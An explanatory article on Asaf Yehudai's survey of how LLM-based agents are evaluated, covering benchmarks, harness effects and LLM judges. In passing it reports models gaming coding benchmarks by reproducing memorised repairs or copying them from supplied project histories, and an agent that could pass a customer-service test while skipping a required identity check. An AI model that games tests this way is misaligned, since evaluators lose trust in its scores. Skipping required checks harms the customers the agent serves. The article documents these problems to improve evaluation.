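# Asaf Yehudai on how to evaluate LLM-based agents

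## Who Asaf Yehudai is and which abilities his survey says an agent needs

Asaf Yehudai is a natural language processing researcher at IBM Research and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and the first author of a survey of methods for testing LLM-based agents. A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text after training on huge amounts of it. An LLM-based agent is a system in which such a model takes a series of actions to complete a task, usually through tools such as a search engine or a booking system.

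The survey has eight authors, from IBM Research, the Hebrew University and Yale. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2025) called their *Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* the first comprehensive mapping of the field. They revised it as *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (2026) for the Findings of ACL 2026, a publication of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

Older tests of language models mostly pose one question and compare the text answer with an answer key. Such tests cannot show whether a system can act over many steps, where a mistake in the second step changes what the system sees in the third. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators often ask whether a model's output is correct, but for an agent they have to ask whether it behaved correctly "over time, under uncertainty, given its constraints".

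A traveller might ask an airline's agent to move a Friday flight to Rome to Saturday morning for at most 100 euros extra. The model processes the request and selects the next step. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, supplies tools, memory and instructions, and runs each step. For instance, it sends the model's search to the airline's database and returns the result. The trajectory is the full sequence of steps, including every tool call and its result. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with an environment (here, perhaps, a copy of the booking database) and a scoring rule. An agent that writes "you now fly on Saturday" without changing the booking would fail a test of the database, even though it would pass one that checked only its text.

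### From clay tablets to agents

The earliest paper on the ACL Anthology's page for Asaf Yehudai is from 2021, with Koren Lazar as first author. It deals with Akkadian, the lingua franca of ancient Mesopotamia. The team trained models to fill gaps in the text of damaged clay tablets, and the models' top five predictions included the missing piece 89 percent of the time. Two papers on machine translation followed. The second, from 2023, was already about evaluation. It measured how well translation systems keep track of which words refer to the same person or thing.

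At IBM he also worked on recognising what a user wants from only a few training examples, the subject of QAID, a 2023 paper listed in dblp's bibliography *Asaf Yehudai*. He later worked on synthetic data, language models as graders and tools for diagnosing agents.

The programme for IGTCloud's *Industry-Academia AI Summit @AWS Tel Aviv* (2026), held in June, lists him as "Asaf Yehudai, PhD" but does not name the university that awarded the degree. He gave a solo talk there, and in its abstract he described agent evaluation as "highly fragmented, costly, and often focused on domain-specific tasks".

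### How the authors chose and arranged the literature

In an appendix to the 2026 text, Yehudai and colleagues describe how they selected papers. They searched Google Scholar, the ACL Anthology and collections of preprints for phrases such as "LLM agent evaluation" and "tool use evaluation". Starting from the most cited results, they checked the works those papers cite and the works that cite them. They kept papers that presented a new benchmark, an evaluation framework or a significant advance in method, and dropped papers that only proposed a new agent. Finally, they asked specialists, including creators of leading benchmarks, about gaps in coverage.

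This procedure is sensible for a field that changes every month, but another team could not repeat it exactly because the appendix gives no cut-off date and no count of papers found or rejected. People who build leading benchmarks also have an interest in which benchmarks a survey features. The authors apply their rule against static question sets loosely, since the planning part still lists school mathematics problems and multiple-choice science questions as background.

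The 2025 version of the survey had four parts: the abilities an agent needs, benchmarks for particular jobs, benchmarks for general agents, and the software that developers use to evaluate their own agents. The 2026 version adds a fifth, which compares benchmarks by features such as where their data come from and whether they check for safety. It also moves most of the detail on abilities into an appendix.

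Yehudai and his coauthors single out four abilities. Planning means deciding which steps to take and in what order. Tool use means carrying out a step correctly with outside software. Self-reflection means changing course in response to feedback, and memory means carrying information forward to later steps or sessions. Planning and self-reflection overlap, since their account of good planning includes detecting and recovering from errors.

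### Planning

Yehudai and colleagues define planning as breaking a problem into subtasks and finding a path through them to a solution. In the flight task, the agent should learn the fare rules before it quotes a price and secure the new seat before it gives up the old one.

PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, tests this with puzzles from classical AI planning. Each puzzle gives a starting state, a set of permitted actions and a goal, and the model must write a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. In a logistics puzzle, the actions might be loading a package, driving a truck to another city and unloading the package. Since the rules are formal, a program can check a plan action by action. Another benchmark, Natural Plan, presents realistic planning problems in everyday language.

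Yehudai and his co-authors conclude that even leading models struggle with long-horizon planning, meaning plans with many dependent steps. In both versions of the survey, they cite PlanBench as evidence that models do well at short-term tactics but badly at long-term strategy, and they add that agents lag behind classical planning programs.

The formal half of that verdict is out of date for the best models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini-3-flash averaged 97 percent on four PlanBench datasets without any special method. GPT-5.4 did much worse unaided, and reached 100 percent on three of the four only with the paper's own method. However, high scores on PlanBench prove little about long plans, because its block-stacking puzzles have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival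 State-of-the-Art Planners*, 2025).

They therefore generated 360 new tasks, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them with one attempt at each, while the best classical planner solved 234 with 30 minutes per task. GPT-3.5 had solved none. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name with a random string, to stop the model from relying on familiar words, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. But on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban it solved only 15 of 45 tasks, compared with 22 for the best planner.

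In a puzzle of this kind, all the facts are given at the start, and no customer changes the request halfway through. In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to real work. They took the trajectories of fifteen recent models on the banking tasks of τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy, and used an automatic pipeline to score seven aspects of each agent's conduct from 0 to 100. The models scored 65 to 84 on planning, but only 34 to 60 on choosing the right action and 30 to 50 on stopping or handing over to a person at the right time.

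Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that beat the classical planners, had the second-lowest planning score of the fifteen. The results therefore support a narrower version of the survey's claim, that leading models can write very long plans when the rules are complete and explicit, but some of the same models plan noticeably worse when they must discover the rules and facts along the way. DeepPlanning, a 2026 benchmark of long tasks with checkable constraints that was added in the survey's revision, supports the claim better.

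### Tool use

A tool call is structured text that names a function and gives values for its parameters. In their appendix, Yehudai and colleagues split tool calling into five sub-tasks, each of which can go wrong separately.

Suppose the traveller writes, "I can't make Friday after all, is there anything on Saturday morning?" The agent first has to recognise the intent: the traveller needs a search of live flights, which general knowledge can't replace. Next it selects a function, which should be the flight search rather than, say, the cancellation tool. Then it maps values to parameters. The destination is Rome and the price cap is 100 euros, but the traveller has given no calendar date, so the agent must work out which date "Saturday" means. The fourth sub-task is execution, in which the system runs the call and the airline's database returns a list of flights. Finally, the agent uses the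 list to write a response, such as an offer of a 9:10 departure for 60 euros more.

These sub-tasks differ in difficulty. In *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants on mobile phones, 14 models averaged 81 percent accuracy in managing the user's intent, 72 percent in filling in parameters, and 70 percent in making calls that depend on earlier calls.

The best-known benchmark for function calling is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Its first version used one-step requests that stated every parameter. A parser broke the model's call into its parts, and fixed rules compared them with the expected call. This check is exact and takes little compute, but the first version didn't test requests that leave a parameter unstated, such as a travel request with no date. The second version added tools from real organisations, and the third added multi-turn conversations in which the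 agent must keep track of what its earlier calls have changed.

ToolSandbox goes further by using tools that have state, so a call may fail unless an earlier call has prepared for it, and by simulating a user who answers the agent during the conversation. Its score measures how closely the agent's trajectory matches a set of milestones, as *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) explains. For the flight, the milestones might be finding the booking, getting the traveller's consent and changing the seat, and the agent could take any route between them. The same paper uses ComplexFuncBench, which suits the flight example because it poses multi-step requests with user constraints that involve real travel services.

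### Self-reflection

In the survey, self-reflection is an agent's ability to understand feedback, revise its beliefs and act differently afterwards. Unlike planning, which can happen before any action, self-reflection requires feedback, such as an error message, a correction or an unexpected result.

Early tests took existing question sets, told the model when it was wrong and checked whether its final answer improved. In 2025, Yehudai and colleagues called this measure coarse and potentially ill-defined. A model can improve its answer by chance. If it misses a four-option medical question and is told so, a blind guess among the remaining options is right a third of the time. The wording of the second prompt can also produce the gain, a problem Yehudai and colleagues take from earlier studies, and so can ordinary variation between runs. Guo and colleagues restored saved banking trajectories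 and repaired single errors in them. In one case, fixing the name of a tool led to a success in one repetition that did not recur.

Guo and colleagues use a stricter measure, "recovery", which they score only where an agent has made an error and had a chance to respond. The agent gets full marks only if it fixes the error and keeps to the fix in later steps. An agent that searches the wrong Saturday, corrects the date and then still books the wrong one has not recovered. The fifteen models they tested scored between 36 and 69, a much wider spread than for planning.

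LLF-Bench, a 2023 attempt at a standard test, gives agents a range of decision-making tasks with feedback in words. It can randomise the phrasing of the instructions and feedback so that agents don't benefit from having adapted to one particular wording. LLM-Evolve stores earlier questions with the feedback on them and shows them to the model as examples when new questions arrive. Reflection-Bench is based on ideas from cognitive science and divides reflection into components such as updating a belief after a surprise.

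None of the three tests has become the standard, probably because they measure different things. One measures whether a model makes better decisions after advice and another whether it learns from old examples, so a model's rank on one gives little basis for predicting its rank on another. Yehudai and colleagues wrote in 2026 that a standardised benchmark or method "remains a critical gap", a sentence that was not in their 2025 section on the subject.

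### Memory

Memory lets an agent keep and retrieve information over long interactions. Yehudai and his co-authors distinguish it from tool use because tools connect an agent to outside resources, while memory preserves the agent's own context. In practice, though, an agent may well use a tool to reach its memory store.

They distinguish three types by content:

- Episodic memory holds past interactions. The agent recalls that this traveller turned down a connection through Frankfurt last month.
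- Semantic memory holds facts, such as the airline's fee for changing a ticket.
- Procedural memory holds knowledge of how to do things, for example that the agent must verify a passenger's identity before it alters a booking.

The first tests in this area were reading tests, in which researchers gave a system a long story or meeting transcript and asked questions about it. StreamBench, from 2024, comes closer to testing what an agent needs. The agent works through a sequence of tasks, such as writing database queries or answering questions that require several facts, and receives feedback as it goes. It can store its past attempts and the feedback in an external memory, and the benchmark measures whether its performance improves over time.

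StreamBench could almost as easily be listed under self-reflection, since an agent's improvement on it depends on using feedback. The 2026 text also cites newer benchmarks for episodic and semantic memory, and reports that current methods have trouble staying consistent over long spans and handling changing information. The section on memory names no dedicated test for procedural memory, the type that would stop an agent from skipping the identity check.

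### Do scores on separate abilities predict success on whole tasks?

Tests of single abilities appeal to developers because they help locate failures. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) notes that a benchmark that breaks tool use into finer skills does this better than one end-to-end score. But an agent could score well on every component and still fail to get a traveller on the right flight, which is the result an airline cares about.

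Guo and colleagues tested the link directly. They described each of their fifteen models by seven scores from tests outside any agent environment, covering reasoning, knowledge, long-text reading and similar skills. They used these scores to predict each model's average result on the banking tasks, each time leaving out all models from the same company. The predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.42, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. When they added scores for observed conduct, such as planning and recovery, the correlation rose to 0.78 and the average error fell from 6.9 to 4.6 points. Part of that gain arises because the conduct scores come from the same trajectories as the task results.

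Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, found ordinary test questions much more informative about agent performance than Guo and colleagues did. Using 100 selected items that involve no agent work, they predicted models' scores on four agent benchmarks with an average error of 3.8 percentage points and a rank correlation of 0.81. Differences in method help reconcile the two findings. *PACE* uses items chosen to serve as a proxy, whereas Guo and colleagues used broad averages on seven abilities fixed in advance. *PACE* also appears to leave out one model at a time, which would keep close relatives of that model in the data and make the prediction easier.

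A good proxy helps a buyer judge which model will probably score higher, but it doesn't show a developer which ability to improve. The seven outside tests that Guo and colleagues used also don't measure planning or tool use as the survey defines them; those appear only among the conduct scores. To test the survey's scheme directly, researchers could take one set of models' scores on PlanBench, BFCL, LLF-Bench and StreamBench and check how well those scores predict success on complete jobs in several domains.

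## How the survey compares benchmarks for particular jobs and for general agents

The second part of the survey covers complete jobs. Yehudai and colleagues concentrate on four kinds of agent: those that use websites, repair software, do scientific research or talk to customers. They only briefly mention agents that play games or control robots.

### Four kinds of job

Most tests of web agents build on Mind2Web or WebArena, both from 2023. In Mind2Web, the agent gets a task and a saved page from a real website, and it picks the next action, such as clicking a button or typing into a field. The agent scores if its action matches the recorded correct one. WebArena puts the agent on working websites made for the test, where it can move freely between pages. At the end, a program checks whether the agent has achieved the goal. The best score Yehudai and colleagues found in April 2026 was 74.3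 percent.

SWE-bench is the main family of tests for software. Each task comes from an issue, a fault report or request on the code-sharing site GitHub, that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests the agent never sees. Some of these tests fail on the old code, while others check that the rest of the program still works. Many of the original tasks had vague descriptions or tests that rejected good repairs, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and released the 500 approved tasks in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI later built SWE-bench Pro, with 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, which often require hours of work and edits to several files.

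Scientific research has no single standard test for agents, so the survey groups benchmarks by stage: finding ideas, designing experiments, writing code and reviewing papers. In CORE-Bench, the agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and must make the code run and answer questions about the results. PaperBench is harder because the agent gets a machine-learning paper without its code and must write the code itself. A language model then grades the attempt against a detailed checklist.

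τ-bench, from the company Sierra, comes closest to the flight example. It has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. As in its successor, τ²-Bench, the agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has tools for reading and changing the company's databases. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with its correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. τ²-Bench, from 2025, adds a telephone company whose customers have tools too. The agent may have to talk a customer through changing a setting on their phone, because it can't change the setting itself.

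### Where the designs differ

The comparison that the survey's authors added in 2026 covers eight benchmarks and sorts them by data curation (where the tasks come from), environment, interface (the means by which the agent acts) and metric. A further column, on safety, has a "yes" only for τ-bench. Mind2Web and τ-bench differ on almost everything else as well:

| | Mind2Web | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
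| Data curation | Records of real web use, which people cleaned and annotated | Tasks that people wrote with some help from a language model |
| Environment | Static: saved pages | Dynamic: a working database and a simulated customer |
| Interface | Graphical: clicking, selecting, typing | Tools: a fixed set of function calls, plus messages |
| Metric | Match between each action and the recorded one | Match between the final database and the correct one |

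Yehudai and colleagues class the data in both SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld as "hybrid", but they give that label to seven of their eight benchmarks, so it distinguishes little between them. SWE-bench Verified consists of public GitHub issues that engineers filtered, while AppWorld, which tests agents that work across several apps, uses an invented world of 100 fictitious users. A model may well have seen the GitHub repairs in training, and for anyone worried about that, this difference matters more than the shared label.

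The two metrics also fail in different ways. Mind2Web gives an agent no credit for a step if it finds the right flight through the search box when the recorded user went through a menu. τ-bench accepts any route to the correct database state, so an agent that skips the identity check can still pass if it books the right seat. Yehudai and colleagues criticise τ-bench for overlooking such policy violations.

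### Why static tests flatter agents

In a static test, the agent's actions don't affect what it sees next. If it opens the wrong booking at the third step, it still sees the right one at the fourth, so the mistake affects only that step. On a working website, the same mistake could make the whole task fail.

Suppose an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, its errors are independent and it can't undo any of them. It completes a 20-step task only if all 20 steps are right, so it succeeds about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). The same agent would score 95 percent on a static test that averages over steps. To complete nine such tasks in ten, it would need to get about 99.5 percent of its steps right.

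Both assumptions are somewhat pessimistic. Agents can often go back a page, and errors tend to cluster in hard tasks, leaving more of the easy ones free of mistakes. But if the agent couldn't undo errors, it would complete 95 percent of its tasks only if every error fell in the other 5 percent.

Some tests of customer service share this weakness. In ALMITA, the agent reads the beginning of a prepared conversation and predicts the next step. The benchmark contains 1,420 such tests, drawn from only 192 conversations. Static tests are appealing because they are easy to produce in large numbers and easy to repeat. Yehudai and colleagues still recommend Mind2Web for offline testing, though they argue that benchmarks must move to dynamic environments as agents take on longer tasks.

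### Two ways to test a general agent

A general agent can do many kinds of job, including in environments that nobody has specially adapted it for. One way to test such an agent is to write tasks that need many skills at once. GAIA has 466 human-written questions that are meant to be conceptually simple for people but require an agent to browse, reason and use several tools. Each has a short, unambiguous answer that a program can check. As agents improved, they saturated the easier part of GAIA, meaning that top systems scored too high for it to distinguish them. Its successor, Gaia2, puts the agent on a simulated phone with email, messaging and a calendar, and adds ambiguous requests, time limits and other agents to work with.

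OSWorld and AppWorld also test work across several applications. In OSWorld, the agent operates a computer through its screen, as a person would, while in AppWorld it writes code that calls the apps directly. A high score on one may therefore be weak evidence of ability on the other. Scores on OSWorld's revised version, OSWorld-Verified, have clustered near the top. In a comparison by R&D World (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 85.0 percent in June, below its preview version's 85.4 percent.

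The other way is to join existing benchmarks. AgentBench combines operating-system commands, databases, games and household tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) puts nine benchmarks on one platform. Its creators spent about $40,000 running nine models through 21,730 attempts, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation*, a post in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR.

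A set of benchmarks shows where an agent is weak, which a single combined score can't do. HAL, however, uses a separate agent setup for each of its nine benchmarks. Users can swap the model but can't run the same agent on all nine, so HAL is a better test of general models than of general agents.

### The model and the harness

An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness. *A Hitchhiker's Guide* compares testing a model to testing an engine, and testing an agent to testing the whole car. In 2026, Yehudai and colleagues recommended that researchers vary the model and the harness separately to tell which one produced a gain. This recommendation was not in their 2025 text.

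A third factor, the limits on a run, can also change scores a lot, as a discrepancy in the survey shows. In the main text, models remain below 25 percent on SWE-bench Pro, but in an appendix the best score is about 46 percent. The lower figure fits the launch results from Scale Labs, in which GPT-5 led with 23.3 percent. The higher one is close to a later leaderboard on Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page, where Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 43.7 percent in runs with no cap on cost and up to 250 turns. GPT-5 scored 36.3 percent there with the same harness as at launch, SWE-Agent, so its 13 extra points probably came from the looser limits and perhaps a higher reasoning setting.

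GPT-5.5 is a more extreme case. R&D World reported that OpenAI's launch material gave it 58.6 percent on SWE-bench Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis measured only 31 when it ran the model in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Neither report explains the gap, though differences in grading may account for some of it.

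The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes one remedy, running every model in the same simple harness. That makes the comparison fairer, but the ranking may hold only for that harness. A model trained to work with other tools could be at a disadvantage. To measure how much the model and the harness each contribute, researchers need to run several models in several harnesses and look for combinations that do unusually well or badly.

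### Exgentic and the case for general agents

Running every combination on many benchmarks is difficult because the benchmarks are built on different assumptions about the agent. *Ready For General Agents?*, from ICLR Blogposts, gives several examples. An agent in τ-bench receives a message and returns a reply or a tool call. An agent in WebArena must return a click, a scroll or a keystroke, and one in Terminal-Bench types commands. An agent built to chat can't run on WebArena until someone writes code to connect the two, and errors in that code can change the score.

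The instructions also cause problems. SWE-bench has no standard instructions for submitting a repair, so each team writes its own. τ-bench has important rules in its sample agent's prompt, including a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. That rule suits a chat model but makes little sense for an agent that acts by writing programs.

*Ready For General Agents?* proposes a common layer between agents and benchmarks. Each benchmark would define its task, permitted actions, observations and stopping conditions once, in an abstract form. The layer would then present them to each agent in the form it normally uses, such as a browser, a command line or a set of tools. The post concludes that existing standards aren't yet enough. Most of the agents it examined support only part of the obvious candidate, the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools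 and data.

Elron Bandel, Yehudai and colleagues introduced a framework for this purpose, Exgentic, in *General Agent Evaluation* (2026). In the survey, Yehudai and colleagues present Exgentic and another framework, Harbor, as first steps towards testing any agent in any environment through a unified protocol. Three of the survey's eight authors, including Yehudai, also worked on Exgentic, so they have a stake in that judgement. *Ready For General Agents?* is more critical of Harbor because it requires agents to work through a command line, even if their developers designed them for something else.

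Exgentic is part of a wider argument for building general agents. In *Agentic Systems Should Be General*, Bandel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) argue that narrow benchmarks constrain development and that most agents can operate only in limited environments. They call for agents that adapt to new settings, from websites and terminals to biology and robotics, and for tests that prioritize adaptiveness.

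Two comparisons in *Ready For General Agents?* support part of this case. On SWE-bench Verified, the specialised SWE-Agent scored 67 percent with 4,161 lines of code, while a general version with 131 lines scored 65 percent at about a seventh of the cost. Both used Claude 4 Sonnet, so the difference reflects the harness. On ASTA Bench, a test of research agents, a specialised system scored 53 percent and a simple general agent scored 44 percent. This comparison is much weaker evidence because the general agent ran on GPT-5 and the specialised one ran on a mix of other models.

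The specialised agent came first in both cases, which counts against the post's claim that simple, general solutions beat specialised ones throughout machine learning. Bandel and colleagues care most about whether an agent can cope with an environment it has never met. Neither comparison tests this, since an agent can score well on a well-known coding benchmark without having that ability. The results do show that a small general harness can come close to a specialised one on some work, which may be enough for a company that would otherwise build a separate agent for every department.

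### How the recommendations have held up

An appendix to the 2026 survey recommends benchmarks for each kind of agent. For agents that rely on images of web pages, the authors choose WebVoyager, but their main text reports evidence that it overestimates performance and describes Online-Mind2Web as a more rigorous alternative. On that evidence, Online-Mind2Web would have been the better first choice. They recommend τ-bench for conversational agents because no other widely used benchmark has replaced it, although they acknowledge that current models already do well on it.

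The survey's advice on software has aged fastest. Yehudai and colleagues call SWE-bench Verified the "dominant gold standard" for coding agents but warn that top scores of about 80 percent bring it close to saturation. By June 2026, Mythos 5 had reached 95.5 percent and the related Fable 5 95.0 percent, according to R&D World.

OpenAI, which had created the Verified version, had already stopped reporting scores on it in February. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function named `get_annotation`, but that name appeared nowhere in the task, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail.

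OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact human repair for one task, and models from Anthropic and Google reproduced similar details for others. This makes the newest scores hard to interpret. The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed, but Mythos 5 failed only about 22 tasks, so it must have passed at least 60 or so of the flawed ones. It may have inferred the unstated requirements, or it may have reproduced repairs from its training data.

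A repair can pass the tests and still not be good enough to use. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three of the projects review repairs by five models and the original human repairs. METR concluded that the maintainers would reject many of the AI repairs that pass. The maintainers covered only 95 of the 500 tasks, but they decide whether to accept repairs as part of their normal work.

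The survey recommends SWE-bench Pro as the harder alternative, as OpenAI did in February. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation a few months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. Some flaws lower scores by rejecting correct work, while others raise scores because the tests are too weak to catch an incomplete repair.

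Updating a benchmark does not always fix these failures. Yehudai and colleagues welcome the rise of "live" benchmarks, which their creators keep updating, and cite the successive versions of BFCL, the function-calling test, and of SWE-bench. A new version can make a benchmark harder again for a while, but SWE-bench Pro drew on the histories of existing software projects, as its predecessor had, and inherited many of the same problems. Programmers wrote each test in those histories to check one particular change, often after long discussions that the agent never sees.

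Artificial Analysis found that some models had copied repairs from the project histories supplied with SWE-bench Pro, so they didn't even need to remember them, The Decoder reported. Evaluators can prevent this. The research group behind Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page deletes the later history and cuts off network access before each run. Artificial Analysis instead replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026. Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

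OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. These tasks would fix the mismatch between descriptions and tests, and keeping them private would make leaks less likely. But private tasks are expensive to write, and outsiders can't audit them the way OpenAI's engineers audited SWE-bench Pro.

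## Whether language models can grade systems and write test data

People have to write, check and replace the tasks in most agent benchmarks, and the short life of SWE-bench Pro shows how quickly those tasks can go out of date. Yehudai and colleagues therefore want to automate more of this work, using language models to generate synthetic test data and LLM judges, which are language models that grade another system's output or behaviour. They expect this to save annotation work and perhaps to capture finer aspects of performance. They also concede that automation could lower the quality of the data, and that a judge without a reference answer is more flexible but less reliable.

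Human grading is also imperfect. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), which the survey cites in support of automated grading, pairs of human evaluators disagreed on roughly 10 to 30 percent of their verdicts about AI development tasks. An automated judge that disagrees with one person on a fifth of cases may therefore be no worse than a second human evaluator.

### Why an accurate grader can rank systems wrongly

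A developer may use a judge to decide whether one answer is good or which of two systems is better. The second use depends on both how many errors the judge makes and how those errors are spread across systems.

A judge that makes fewer errors can still rank two systems in the wrong order if its errors favor one of them. Suppose system A gives good answers 60 percent of the time and system B 55 percent. One judge errs at random on 20 percent of answers. It passes 80 percent of A's good answers and 20 percent of A's bad ones, so A scores 56 percent (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). B scores 53 percent by the same calculation, so A still ranks first. A second judge's only mistake is to pass a fifth of B's bad answers. It is wrong on 9 percent of B's answers and none of A's, yet it ranks B first, with 64 percent (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.2) to A's 60.

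More generally, if a judge passes a share *t* of good answers and a share *f* of bad ones, a system with a true success rate *q* scores *f* + (*t* − *f*)*q*. If *t* and *f* are the same for every system and *t* is larger than *f*, the better system scores higher. The gap between two systems' scores is the true gap multiplied by *t* − *f*, which is 0.6 for the first judge, so the developer needs more answers to detect it.

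*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) finds that this guarantee holds for two-level scores, such as pass and fail, but not for scores with three or more levels. Suppose a bad answer is worth 0, a mediocre one 1 and a good one 2. Half of A's answers are good and half are bad, so A averages 1.0. Nine in ten of B's answers are mediocre and the rest are bad, so B averages 0.9. A judge that mistakes every mediocre answer for a good one, whichever system wrote it, would rank B above A, with averages of 1.8 and 1.0.

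### JuStRank

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, ran the first large-scale test of judges as rankers of systems. Yehudai is one of the six authors, and the paper appeared at the ACL's 2025 conference. They took the answers of 63 systems to 500 difficult user requests from the Arena Hard benchmark and had 48 judges score each answer, which produced about 1.5 million scores. Eight of the judges were reward models, which developers train to give an answer a single quality score. The other 40 were ten language models, each with four different formats for its verdict:

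| Format | What the judge returns | Average agreement with the human ranking (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | A score from 0 to 100 | 0.75 |
| Labels | One of five labels, from "Very Bad" to "Very Good" | 0.74 |
| Anchor | A preference between the answer and one from an early GPT-4 | 0.71 |
| Token probabilities | The probability of "yes" rather than "no" to the question whether the answer is good | 0.68 |

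They turned the scores into rankings in four ways. The mean and the median use only a system's own scores. The win rate compares a system with the others on each request and is the share of those comparisons in which it scores higher. The Bradley-Terry method gives the systems the strengths that best explain which system beat which.

They took the human ranking from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B with labels and win rates, reached 0.83, so it ordered about 91 percent of pairs the same way people did. A reward model a ninth of its size came second with 0.82.

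The format mattered nearly as much as the model. How the team combined scores made no significant difference on average, though it could matter a lot for a particular judge. With token probabilities, Mistral-large reached 0.73 when the team averaged its scores and 0.36 when they took medians. With labels, it reached 0.81.

Gera and colleagues also compared their results with RewardBench, which tests judges on individual pairs of answers. Judges that did better on RewardBench weren't always better at ranking systems. That supports treating the two as separate skills, but the prompts differed slightly, and some reward models may be overfitted to RewardBench.

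The paper's most useful contribution is a way to separate two habits of judges. For each pair of systems, the team calculated how often a judge scored one above the other, ignoring ties, and compared this with the human votes. Some judges exaggerated the human preference. For example, where people preferred the stronger system about 80 percent of the time, Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it more than 90 percent of the time.

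To measure this "decisiveness", they plotted the judge's win rates against the human ones and fitted a cumulative beta distribution with both parameters set to the same value, α. At α = 1 the curve is a straight line, and the judge neither exaggerates nor understates the gaps between systems. A higher α gives a steeper S-shape. GPT-4o with labels had an α of 5.5. Llama-3.1-8B with token probabilities had an α of 0.6, so it made systems look closer together than people did.

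A judge's bias towards a system is the average difference, over all the system's opponents, between the win rate the judge gives it and its expected win rate. The team took the expected win rate from the fitted curve because, measured against the raw votes, a decisive judge would seem to favour every strong system. A judge's overall bias, δ, is the standard deviation of these differences across systems. Most judges favoured the model Athene-70B so strongly that they often ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Since many judges shared these biases, averaging their verdicts would not remove them.

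More decisive judges tended to rank systems better (the correlation between α and τ was 0.55), and more biased judges tended to rank them worse (−0.56 between δ and τ). This fits the worked example, because exaggerating the gap between two systems doesn't change their order, but favouring one of them can reverse it.

### A test with newer judges

The Arena data that Gera and colleagues used did not include the requests or answers, so people and judges were assessing different material. Han and Kim (2026) avoided this mismatch in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* by giving five recent models 4,000 Arena comparisons on which people had already voted. They preregistered a prediction that the median τ would be above 0.8, but it was 0.67. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 0.89, the larger Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.67, and GPT-6 Luna reached only 0.17.

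The test included only nine systems, so a single reversed pair changes τ by almost 0.06, and small differences between judges mean little. Luna, however, put 15 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. Han and Kim also point out that a high τ means a judge's preferences are close to those of Arena voters, which doesn't make its verdicts more correct.

Adding a second judge was of limited help. On 23 pairs of systems where people had a clear preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the human favourite 22 times and got the same pair wrong. Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 pairs and was right on seven. When Han and Kim required Luna to agree with one of the other two, seven of the eight remaining verdicts were right, but 15 pairs had no verdict. Without human votes, a developer can't tell whether two judges that agree are right.

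### Why mediocre models make good anchors

Many benchmarks have the judge compare two models' answers. With 22 models, comparing all 231 pairs on 750 prompts takes 173,250 judgements. Arena-Hard avoids this by comparing every model with one fixed opponent, the anchor. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, put the cost at about $20 per model.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of anchor matters. The researchers had five judges compare all pairs of 22 models on Arena-Hard-v2.0. They then used each model in turn as the anchor and checked how closely the resulting ranking matched the one from all pairs. Models from the middle of the ranking generally worked best, and those at the top and bottom worked worst.

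A very strong or very weak model makes a poor anchor. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts. When two models both lose to o3, a developer learns little about which of them is better. A very weak anchor is also uninformative, because almost every model beats it.

The team calls a prompt informative for two models if the models get different verdicts against the anchor. A slight loss and a clear loss count as different verdicts. On average, 45 percent of comparisons were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61 percent with o3 Mini, the best anchor by this measure.

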